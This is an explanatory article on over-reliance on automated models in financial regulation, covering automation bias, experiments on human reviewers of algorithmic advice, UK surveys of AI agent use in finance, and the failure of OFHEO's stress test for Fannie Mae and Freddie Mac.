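# Over-reliance on automated systems in financial regulation and supervision

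## How automated systems entered financial supervision

Financial supervision is the continuing examination of banks, insurers and other firms by a public authority. Writing the rules for those firms is a separate job, though the same body often does both. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. In the United States, the Federal Reserve shares the work with several other agencies. Supervisors read the returns that firms file, question managers, inspect records, and order changes when they find problems. Much of the job is judging things that nobody can observe directly, such as whether borrowers will repay ten-year loans.

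Models now do much of that judging. In this field, a model is any quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, score or alert that someone acts on, from a spreadsheet formula to a neural network. Over-reliance begins when people who act on a model's output stop asking whether it is right. It is one source of model risk, the risk of loss or bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused.

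### Where models enter

Capital is the money from a bank's owners that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks must hold more of it against riskier assets, so someone has to measure the risk. In 1996 the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on minimum standards for banks, began to let banks calculate part of their capital requirement with their own models if the supervisor approved. A lower risk estimate reduces the capital a bank needs, so supervisors are judging models from banks that have an incentive to produce low estimates.

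In a stress test, a firm or its supervisor estimates the losses from an imagined shock, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and checks whether the firm's capital would cover them. The result depends on how bad a shock the designers imagine and how strongly they assume losses respond to it, neither of which they can look up.

Firms run other models every day. Transaction monitoring software compares customers' payments with fixed rules or learned patterns and alerts bank staff to investigate when something looks like money laundering. Credit scoring estimates the chance of default from a borrower's history, and lenders use the score to approve, refuse or price a loan. Supervisors mostly encounter these systems indirectly, when they examine whether a firm's controls work.

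Supervisors also run models. No authority has enough examiners to visit every firm often, so an authority may rank firms by a risk score and send examiners to those near the top. If a firm's score is wrongly low, examiners may not visit it for years, even though nobody decided that they should stay away. Suptech, short for supervisory technology, means the data and AI tools that an authority uses in its own supervisory work. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), covers suptech in part of a chapter.

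### Over-reliance and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary information, even when that information is correct. A supervisor who trusts a bank's low risk score over an examiner's worried memo may be showing this bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring decisions, quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". Experiments have found the bias in both experts and beginners.

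Over-reliance on automated systems produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a launderer keeps each payment just under the alert threshold, and the analyst, who would have spotted the pattern on a bank statement, never opens one. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output despite available evidence against it. For example, the software matches a customer to a name on a sanctions list, and the analyst freezes the account although the passport on file shows a different date of birth. Checking alerts more carefully prevents errors of commission but not errors of omission, because those involve no alert to check.

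Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that people believe is reliable. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, it arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Many offices have such competing tasks. For example, an analyst with forty customer files to finish will skim an alert queue that has produced only false alarms for months.

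People lose skills through disuse more slowly. If a lender has approved business loans by score for ten years and a recession then makes the score useless, it may have no staff who can read a company's accounts well enough to assess loans without the score.

People can also rely too little on algorithms. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. For example, a credit committee may stop using a model's default forecasts after one large error but keep trusting a colleague who has been wrong more often. This makes it harder to interpret overrides, which are human decisions that depart from the system's recommendation. Many overrides may mean that a bank's staff are catching the model's errors or that they are stubbornly rejecting good advice, while very few may mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

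### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of why capable people end up unable to check a machine. The paper is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers automate partly because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

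Operators need practice to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched for a long time may be a beginner again. Diagnosing faults also becomes harder without practice, because people best recall knowledge they use often, and they acquire it by acting and seeing what happens. Yet operators are called on to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running. Bainbridge also noted that the automated plants of 1983 relied on former manual operators, whose skills later operators could not be expected to have.

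Watching an automated system is no easier. Research on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge called monitoring an automated plant "an impossible task", even for an alert operator. The plant has a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions one by one as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why human judgement should settle which results are acceptable.

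The remedies in Bainbridge's paper all have drawbacks. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Designers could make the computer use methods and work at a speed that a person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Training has to teach general strategies because nobody can rehearse an unknown fault. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

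The argument's point about speed applies less to finance than to a chemical plant, but its point about feedback applies more. A plant operator may have seconds to act and needs time to work out what the process is doing, while a supervisor reviewing a capital model usually has weeks. But an operator who misjudges a valve sees the pressure change, whereas a supervisor who wrongly accepts a model of mortgage losses may not find out until the next recession, and can hardly build skill from feedback that comes once a decade.

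Recent work extends the argument to AI agents, which plan and carry out steps towards a goal with limited human involvement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites what it calls emerging evidence linking sustained use of AI to lost skills, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance. It also warns that some users may never acquire the skills. Experts over-rely on AI too, especially when they work slightly outside their expertise, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

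### Three situations

Bainbridge had one person and one machine in mind. Finance has that arrangement, and two others in which the individual's attention matters less.

In the familiar case of over-reliance, a reviewer accepts an output they could have disagreed with. For example, an analyst closes an alert, a lender follows a credit score, or a supervisor relies on an AI summary without opening the document. How often they are wrong to accept the output depends on their time, attention and skill.

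Sometimes an authority's own rules require it to use a particular model. A firm that passes the prescribed calculation has then met the requirement, even if the authority's staff doubt the model. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that backed much of American mortgage lending, used a prescribed stress test of this kind in the years before the government took control of both companies in 2008. In such cases, telling officials to be more sceptical achieves little unless the rule also changes.

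A supervisor may also accept a firm's own model. The firm designs the model, runs it and reports the result, and the supervisor decides how far to rely on it while seeing less of its workings than the firm does. JPMorgan's American supervisors were in this position in 2012, when the bank lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. Automation bias explains only part of what can go wrong, because the supervisor is trusting both the model and a firm with its own interests.

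### In the loop and on the loop

The usual response to these worries is to involve a person. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves each output or action before it takes effect, so a suspicious payment waits until an officer releases it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, so the software blocks and releases payments unless an officer stops it.

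Requiring a person to approve every action gives them a veto, but it also generates many approvals, and nothing makes the person read before approving. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a paper on the oversight of AI agents, warns that a user may keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement. Putting the person on the loop removes these approvals but leaves them watching a system on which very little happens, a job that Bainbridge thought humanly impossible.

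Firms already doubt that a person can approve everything an AI system does. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, at which participants said that the rise of AI agents challenges the idea of a human in the loop. Several also thought the traditional way of validating a model, by understanding how it maps inputs to outputs, would not last as agents and generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) spread. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Firms have an interest in lighter validation, but the technical difficulty they describe is real. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* (2026) reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator similarly wants controls that match an application's authority and potential impact, without human approval of every output, and that 30% of institutions responding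 to its July and August 2026 survey already used agents.

### How far automation has gone

Some of the most detailed figures on what firms let AI do come from the United Kingdom. The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of firms, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% were using AI. Only 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. Among those 105, 80% had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to do so within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), an article on a technology news site. DIGIT also gives the split by autonomy, in which one firm can appear in several rows:

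| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, where a person must approve certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Firms are cautious about the most sensitive tasks. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. The 80% figure in the top row is less reassuring than it looks, because a person who decides on a machine's advice is exposed to automation bias, and the figure doesn't measure how often that person disagrees with the advice.

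The answers about how well firms understand their systems are more troubling. Firms relied on deep technical understanding for 77% of the systems they built themselves, but for 24% of those from outside suppliers. The summaries can also be read as giving percentages of firms rather than of systems.

Most surveyed firms relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for the AI systems they bought in, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Suppliers' systems made up 39% of all reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, meaning the ones with the most effect on the business. For that last group, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). A few large firms heavily influence these totals, since ten respondents accounted for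 62% of the highly material systems.

Controls were also stronger before launch than after it. About 94% of full-survey respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. Firms at the roundtables told the Bank that monitoring could make up for models that nobody can fully explain, yet about half of the survey respondents did not report doing it.

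The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), offers a rough comparison. It drew on responses from 118 firms, of which 75% used AI. Only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used was reported by 46%, while 34% claimed a complete one. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2% of AI uses, which is not comparable with the 2% reported in 2026 because the later figure is a share of firms. The respondents and the scope of the questions also changed, so some of the rise from 75% to 86% may reflect who answered. Both surveys describe only the firms that took part, which may not resemble the rest of the sector.

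## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch a system's errors

Experiments can measure how often human reviewers catch a system's mistakes, because the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong. A regulator's survey can show how many firms use human reviewers, but not how often they catch mistakes. In some experiments people followed bad advice most of the time, while in others they made little use of good advice. Loan officers who overruled a model improved some decisions and made others worse.

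### The flight simulator

Much of this research goes back to a flight simulation that the psychologist Linda Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever something needed a response. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Skitka warned this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. Over eight flights, the aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on six others.

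Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41%), compared with 0.18 (about 3%) for students without it. Errors of commission were more common than these errors of omission. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (about 65%), although they could have caught each one by checking the instruments. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment of this design in 1999, and Aviation Today (2000) treated it as a warning about modern cockpits.

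The students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its directives by a similar margin. A person can therefore doubt a system and still do what it recommends, so telling a bank's staff that models are fallible may not prevent over-reliance.

Students with the aid still scored higher overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked properly and about 6 fewer right on the 12 where it failed. If a mistake on one of those 12 did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the students would have done better without the aid.

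The students had to steer while checking the system, so they had less time to check than an analyst reviewing a file would. Analysts' error rates would therefore probably be lower. Later experiments that gave people a decision to think about have often found that they relied on the system too little.

### People who reject good advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how members of the American public and cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, used advice from a decision-support system. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The design could detect only errors of commission, so it does not show how many problems either group would have missed if the system had given no advice.

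*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. Each professional's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

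One group of professionals chose without a model's grades. A second group saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the second and third groups which kind of model they had.

Most participants would have earned more if they had always followed either model. They picked the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the two applicants' overall grades were two steps apart, and earned no more than people who chose alone. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

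Reviewers who often disregard a system's advice can evidently lose most of its benefit and still adopt its bias. Professionals who chose alone favoured women, while those who saw the generic model's grades discriminated against women. Professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one.

Prior beliefs may explain part of this. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general automation bias, but participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether an algorithm or a person had made it. The researchers call this selective adherence. Similarly, an examiner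 who already distrusts small lenders might accept a bad risk score for a small lender but question the same score for a large one.

Research on courts adds a reason to want some overrides. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, algorithmic advice has had only modest effects in laboratory studies, and in one, participants changed their predictions in just 7% of cases. Judges in real courts often override the algorithm, and some of them outperform it. When researchers gave a model extra details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances and homelessness, it predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the worse judges' decisions less accurately. The better judges were apparently using facts that the algorithm lacked.

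In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information about the patient did.

### Loan officers who can overrule a model

Lending is the closest of these settings to financial supervision, and some solid evidence there supports discretion. Costello, Down and Mehta ran a randomised field experiment on 428 lenders who used a machine-generated credit model to decide how much trade credit to extend, that is, how much business customers could buy now and pay for later. Half of the lenders received more freedom to depart from the model. This half reduced their credit risk more than the others did, especially on private clients without social media accounts, about whom the model presumably had less information.

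*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports an experiment at a large European savings bank where a human banker had the final say over investment advice from an AI system. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, and customers were more likely to follow it than advice from the AI alone, particularly on riskier decisions. This helped customers because the advice was good, but if the banker had approved a mistake, their greater trust would have increased their losses.

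The most detailed evidence on when overrides help comes from a lender to small businesses in China. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. An AI model recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then spent about half an hour online with the applicant and made the final decision. The paper compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the loan would have earned on the AI's terms.

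The officers' decisions earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 under the AI's recommendations. But their changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. They did better when their notes contained facts that the model could not easily use, such as a borrower's son being willing to help with repayments. They did worse on loans to people from their own home town, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse when they asked for figures that the AI had already processed, which Chen and colleagues treat as a sign of algorithm aversion. One officer told them that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model".

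The average gain is uncertain because nobody knows what would have happened if the lender had followed the AI's recommendations, which were to refuse about 61% of the loans in the sample. Chen and colleagues assume that defaults would have been as likely as they actually were, which may underestimate how many defaults the AI would have prevented by turning away bad borrowers. Their comparison between good and bad overrides depends less on that assumption.

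Chen and colleagues cite two other lending studies, one of small-business loans and one of car loans, in which a model working alone beat people working alone. They also cite experiments by Commerford and colleagues, who found algorithm aversion among auditors. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination by AI systems, cites a study in which most lenders' overrides were no better than random or systematically favoured groups that already had an advantage.

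None of these studies tested bank examiners, and the loan officers had two advantages that examiners lack. They made many similar decisions, approving 792 loans each on average in 2024, and their employer could see fairly soon which borrowers had repaid.

### When review is worth having

A reviewer's correct overrides remove errors, but mistaken overrides add new ones. In a hypothetical example, a model decides 1,000 files and gets 50 wrong. An independent reviewer catches 80% of the errors but also wrongly overrides 5% of the 950 correct results. A deferential reviewer catches only 20% of the errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct results. The last column of the table gives a missed model error ten times the weight of a wrongful override.

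| | Model errors caught | Model errors missed | Correct results wrongly overridden | Wrong results in total | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Deferential reviewer | 10 | 40 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 409.5 |
| Independent reviewer | 40 | 10 | 47.5 | 57.5 | 147.5 |

The independent reviewer increases the total number of wrong results. The system produces 19 correct results for every wrong one, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides adds more errors than a high rate of catches removes. The deferential reviewer reduces the total by only one per 2,000 files, which would hardly justify a reviewer's salary.

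Weighting missed errors more heavily than wrongful overrides reverses the ranking, even at weights well below ten. The independent reviewer does better than no review once a missed error counts about 1.2 times as much as a wrongful override, and better than the deferential reviewer once it counts about 1.3 times as much. In supervision the ratio is often well above 1.3, because an unnecessary visit to a sound bank costs far less than a missed visit to a failing one.

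The rule behind the table is short. Let *e* be the share of the model's results that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, *f* the share of correct results that the reviewer wrongly overrides, and *k* the cost of a missed error relative to a wrongful override. Leaving aside the reviewer's pay, review lowers the total cost when

*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / (*k* × *e*)

If 5% of results are wrong and a missed error costs the same as a wrongful override, the right-hand side is 19. The independent reviewer's ratio is 80 to 5, or 16, which is too low, but the deferential reviewer's is 20 to 1, which is high enough. If a missed error costs ten times as much as a wrongful override, the right-hand side drops to 1.9 and both reviewers pass. A reviewer who overrides at random rejects wrong and correct results at the same rate, so their ratio is 1, and they are worth having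 only if a missed error costs more than 19 times as much as a wrongful override.

Review gets harder to justify as the model improves. If the model made one error in 1,000 files and *k* were still ten, the threshold would be about 100. The loss would be 10 without review, 18 with the deferential reviewer and 52 with the independent reviewer. This calculation is generous to the reviewers because it assumes they would still catch the same share of errors, even though they would rarely see one.

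A bank that judged reviewers only by how often their overrides are right could pick the wrong one. About 51% of the deferential reviewer's overrides are right, compared with 46% of the independent reviewer's, but the deferential reviewer misses 40 out of 50 errors.

One way around the problem is to review fewer files. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine people and models, distinguishes reviewing every output from learning to abstain, where the system assigns each case either to the model or to a person. Suppose the system in the example could pick out 100 doubtful files that contained 30 of the 50 errors. The independent reviewer would catch 24 of them and spoil only 3.5 correct results, leaving 29.5 wrong results in all, far fewer than under any arrangement in the table. But the other 20 errors would be in files nobody reviewed. If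 a missed error counts ten times as much as a spoiled result, the weighted total would be 263.5, worse than the 147.5 from having the same person review everything.

Sending doubtful cases to a person also assumes that the person judges them well. *Unequal Uncertainty* questions this assumption for lending, and warns that if the overrides follow the lender's prejudices, members of protected groups can end up worse off than if the model had decided alone.

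### What decides which error people make

Attention matters most for errors of omission. The students in Skitka's experiment had a continuous joystick task, and the aid did not make the work feel easier. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added less value at peak hours and on working days around national holidays. They attributed this to mental fatigue, though their profit measure cannot distinguish a tired officer who accepts a bad recommendation from one who makes a careless change.

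Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones, as Bainbridge's argument about vigilance implies. Patrick Hall of George Washington University made the same point about banks' AI reviewers in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*. The automated aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12 events in 100, far more often than a bank would tolerate in a payment system. Reviewers of a more reliable commercial system may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors than her students did.

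Holding people responsible may not solve this. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found that pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Similarly, Skitka's students made more errors of both kinds if they believed the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

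Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that had never appeared. A reviewer may therefore mistakenly believe they checked the underlying file when they sign a statement saying so.

Pay has clearer effects. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014, *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*) studied a controlled experiment in which a bank paid loan officers by loan volume. The officers made 31% more loans, and the default rate rose by 24%, even though the approved loans looked no different on paper. The officers had given more weight to hard information, such as recorded figures, and overlooked unfavourable facts that the application form did not capture. The bank's default model also lost its predictive power, so paying reviewers for speed can damage the model they are supposed to check.

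Paying officers for loan quality also solved only some of the problems. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to count defaults when it assessed its officers. Soft information then added more value and conflicts of interest did less harm, but algorithm aversion and fatigue did more harm. Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have unintentionally made those two problems worse. An officer who expects blame for a default has a reason to change the AI's terms even when they are sound.

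Thirteen of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre study took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. Participants complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, and they wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

### Which remedies work

Skitka tested several simple remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. Neither adding a second person nor showing the word "Verify" beside every directive made a significant difference to either kind of error. Students told that they must check each directive did not do significantly better than students told that they could.

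Only explaining the two kinds of error and how people come to make them helped. Students with this training followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, against 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed unannounced events just as often. Banks rely heavily on second signatures and on-screen reminders, the two measures that did not reduce errors in this experiment. The second student also had multiplication problems to do, but second signatories in banks have other work to do as well.

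Explanations have helped reviewers in lending, under particular conditions. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Lu described the results in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was already highly accurate, and the improvement came from a small number of cases in which evaluators noticed that its stated reasons were inconsistent. Seeing the reasons barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but made their disagreements more accurate. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed too much made their decisions worse. In the terms of the worked example, explanations raised *c* without raising *f*.

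In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) report a related experiment at an Asian microloan company, in which evaluators decided significantly better when they had both a large amount of information about the borrower and the machine's explanations. The Joint Research Centre's participants also saw how the model had graded each characteristic of each applicant, but this did not help them much. They had no information that the model lacked, so they could see how it had reached a grade but had nothing independent to check the grade against.

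Another proposal is to make reviewers decide before they see the output. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes a person think about the problem before accepting an answer. A 2021 experiment, *To trust or to think*, found that cognitive forcing functions can reduce over-reliance on AI, according to *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024). The method gives a bank a record of the reviewer's judgment before the machine could influence it, but the reviewer has to do the whole job each time, which removes much of the reason for buying the machine. Hall gives the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them.

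There is much less evidence for planting errors and rotating reviews. *Another potential AI problem* presents both as recommendations from the consultant Leigh Coney and describes no trial of either. Coney suggests that companies periodically insert errors into AI outputs, track how many the reviewers find and share the results anonymously with the team. Coney would also rotate reviews among teams and appoint a weekly "AI skeptic".

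The case for planting errors is still stronger than the case against it. Planting makes errors less rare, and experiments have found that seeing an aid fail affects people more strongly than a run of good results does. It also lets a firm measure *c*, which it otherwise cannot know because it has no count of the errors that everyone missed. If a firm plants 50 errors in a month and its reviewers find 10, they resemble the deferential reviewer. However, the firm can plant only errors that it can imagine, and reviewers may learn to spot planted errors without getting better at anything else. The firm must also ensure that planted errors never reach a customer.

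Rotating staff might stop them from growing too comfortable with a system, but it also moves them on just as they learn its weaknesses. Chen and colleagues left out the first six months of the lender's new arrangement because officers probably needed time to learn to work with the AI.

When Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company, asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework, 34% chose automation bias, 27% misaligned incentives and 21% a skills gap. The survey did not measure how often their own reviewers defer to a system, and the experiments suggest that some of those reviewers may defer too little.

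Lawmakers have mostly assumed that human review works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green 2022) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, so requiring a reviewer may make a bad algorithm seem legitimate. The lending experiments suggest that this conclusion is too broad when the reviewer has information the model lacks. Green's proposed remedy avoids this objection because it would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works before adopting the algorithm.

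## The stress test that passed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The staff of the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) had far less freedom to overrule their model than the loan officers in the lending experiments did, because a federal regulation specified the model, its coefficients and its scenario. OFHEO supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders and either keep them or guarantee them for investors. By mid-2008 the two companies held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. They earned a small fee on each guaranteed loan and bore the loss if the borrower defaulted.

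Both companies passed OFHEO's stress test in all 24 quarters it was in force, from the third quarter of 2002 to the second quarter of 2008. On 6 September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control of them through a procedure called conservatorship. The Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015), a paper by three Federal Reserve economists, reconstructs the main part of the test to explain why it missed the danger.

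### How the test worked

When Congress created OFHEO in 1992, it set two capital requirements for the companies. The minimum requirement was 2.5% of the assets on a company's balance sheet plus 0.45% of the mortgages it guaranteed. The risk-based requirement was the amount a company would need to survive ten years of heavy credit losses and large interest-rate moves, plus 30% for management and operational risk. OFHEO calculated the risk-based requirement every quarter in four steps.

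1. **Estimate default and prepayment.** OFHEO estimated how likely borrowers were to default or to repay early, since a borrower who has repaid pays no more fees and can no longer default. The predictors included the loan's age, its size relative to the home's value, and the probability that the borrower owed more than the home was worth. The data were a 10% sample of the companies' own loans, made between 1979 and 1997.
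2. **Adjust to a benchmark loss.** The law required losses in the test to be "reasonably related" to a bad episode in the past. OFHEO had to find the worst losses on loans made over at least two consecutive years in neighbouring states with at least 5% of the American population. It settled on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and adjusted the model's coefficients accordingly.
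3. **Run current loans through ten stressed years.** OFHEO applied the adjusted model to the mortgages the companies had at that moment, once with interest rates rising sharply and once with rates falling. In both runs, house prices followed the path they had taken in Texas and its neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993.
4. **Compute the capital needed.** OFHEO projected each quarter's income and losses, allowing for what the companies would recover by selling repossessed homes, and converted the total into a sum in today's money. The worse of the two interest-rate runs set the requirement.

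OFHEO took almost a decade to produce the rule. In a 2002 article in the series *Fannie Mae Papers*, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that if the companies met the new standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

In practice, the stress test required less capital than the simpler minimum requirement. Freddie Mac's risk-based requirement stayed below 2% of assets from 2003 to 2007, while its minimum requirement ranged from 3.0% to 4.5%. Fannie Mae's early passes were also based on faulty accounts. Corrected figures showed that its capital was below the minimum requirement in 2002 and 2003, and almost exactly equal to the risk-based requirement in 2003.

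### Why the forecasts were too low

Frame and colleagues studied 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had published every equation and coefficient, so they could run its model on a commercial dataset of the companies' loans. To separate the model's faults from the scenario's, they first ran the model with the actual path of house prices and interest rates.

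Even when given actual house prices, the model predicted far too few defaults. It forecast a two-year default rate of around 0.5% in both 2007 and 2008, but the actual rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. Over the whole crisis, defaults were four to five times the forecast.

The main reason was that OFHEO never re-estimated the coefficients. In data from before 2000, a borrower whose loan covered more than 90% of the home's value was about four times as likely to default as one whose loan covered less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the ratio in recent data was 16, but OFHEO's model still used the old relationship.

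When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the same model every quarter on the latest seven years of data, the forecast errors after 2006 fell by about half. They then added credit scores, a marker for loans with little or no proof of income, local unemployment and county-level house prices. This version predicted the surge in defaults in 2006 and 2007 but later predicted too many. Most of the improvement came from unemployment and county prices, while credit scores and the marker for missing proof of income made little difference.

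The scenario was also mild. House prices in OFHEO's scenario rose by 2% over the first ten quarters, then fell by 11% from peak to trough. In the actual bust, they fell by almost 18%. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, so the scenario didn't expose new loans to falling prices during their riskiest period.

Frame and colleagues caution that a stress test is not necessarily flawed just because later events were worse than its scenario. A supervisor could choose a scenario so extreme that neither company could ever fail, but the cost of holding that much capital might exceed the benefit. The national fall in house prices was also larger than any in the available records, and the credit rating agencies failed to foresee it too. They do think it fair to criticise the ten quarters of rising prices. This criticism relies little on hindsight, since one of the studies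 they cite on the timing of defaults dates from 2000, before OFHEO had finished the rule.

### What a better test would have revealed

Frame and colleagues next ran the full ten-year test with each version of the model, first using OFHEO's house-price scenario and then using actual house prices after 2006. They compared the projected losses with the minimum capital for guarantees, which was 0.45% of the loans. The table gives the date losses first passed that level.

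| Model | OFHEO's price scenario | Actual price path |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Around the start of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | Near the end of 2007 | Late 2006 |

OFHEO's original model crossed the threshold in the quarter when the government took over the companies. Re-estimating the model would have made it cross three quarters earlier. Adding variables hardly changed the date but greatly increased the projected losses. By the time of the conservatorships, the original model projected losses of 0.51% of the loans, the re-estimated one 1.7% and the one with added variables about 3.7%.

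Using the real price path would also have brought the original model's warning forward by three quarters. With all the improvements, the warning would have come almost two years before the conservatorships. But nobody in 2006 could have known how prices would move, so the middle column is a fairer guide to what OFHEO could have learned by maintaining its model properly.

A warning at the end of 2007 would have come when prices were already falling. To act on it, OFHEO would have had to make the companies raise a great deal of capital quickly, charge higher fees or shrink. Frame and colleagues point out that each of these would have made mortgages harder to get, which might have deepened the crisis.

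The test also covered only the loans that the companies already had, a problem that updating would not have fixed. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not include them. Taken literally, the reconstructed results imply that the companies could have survived the same housing bust with no capital if it had come two years earlier, which Frame and colleagues find implausible.

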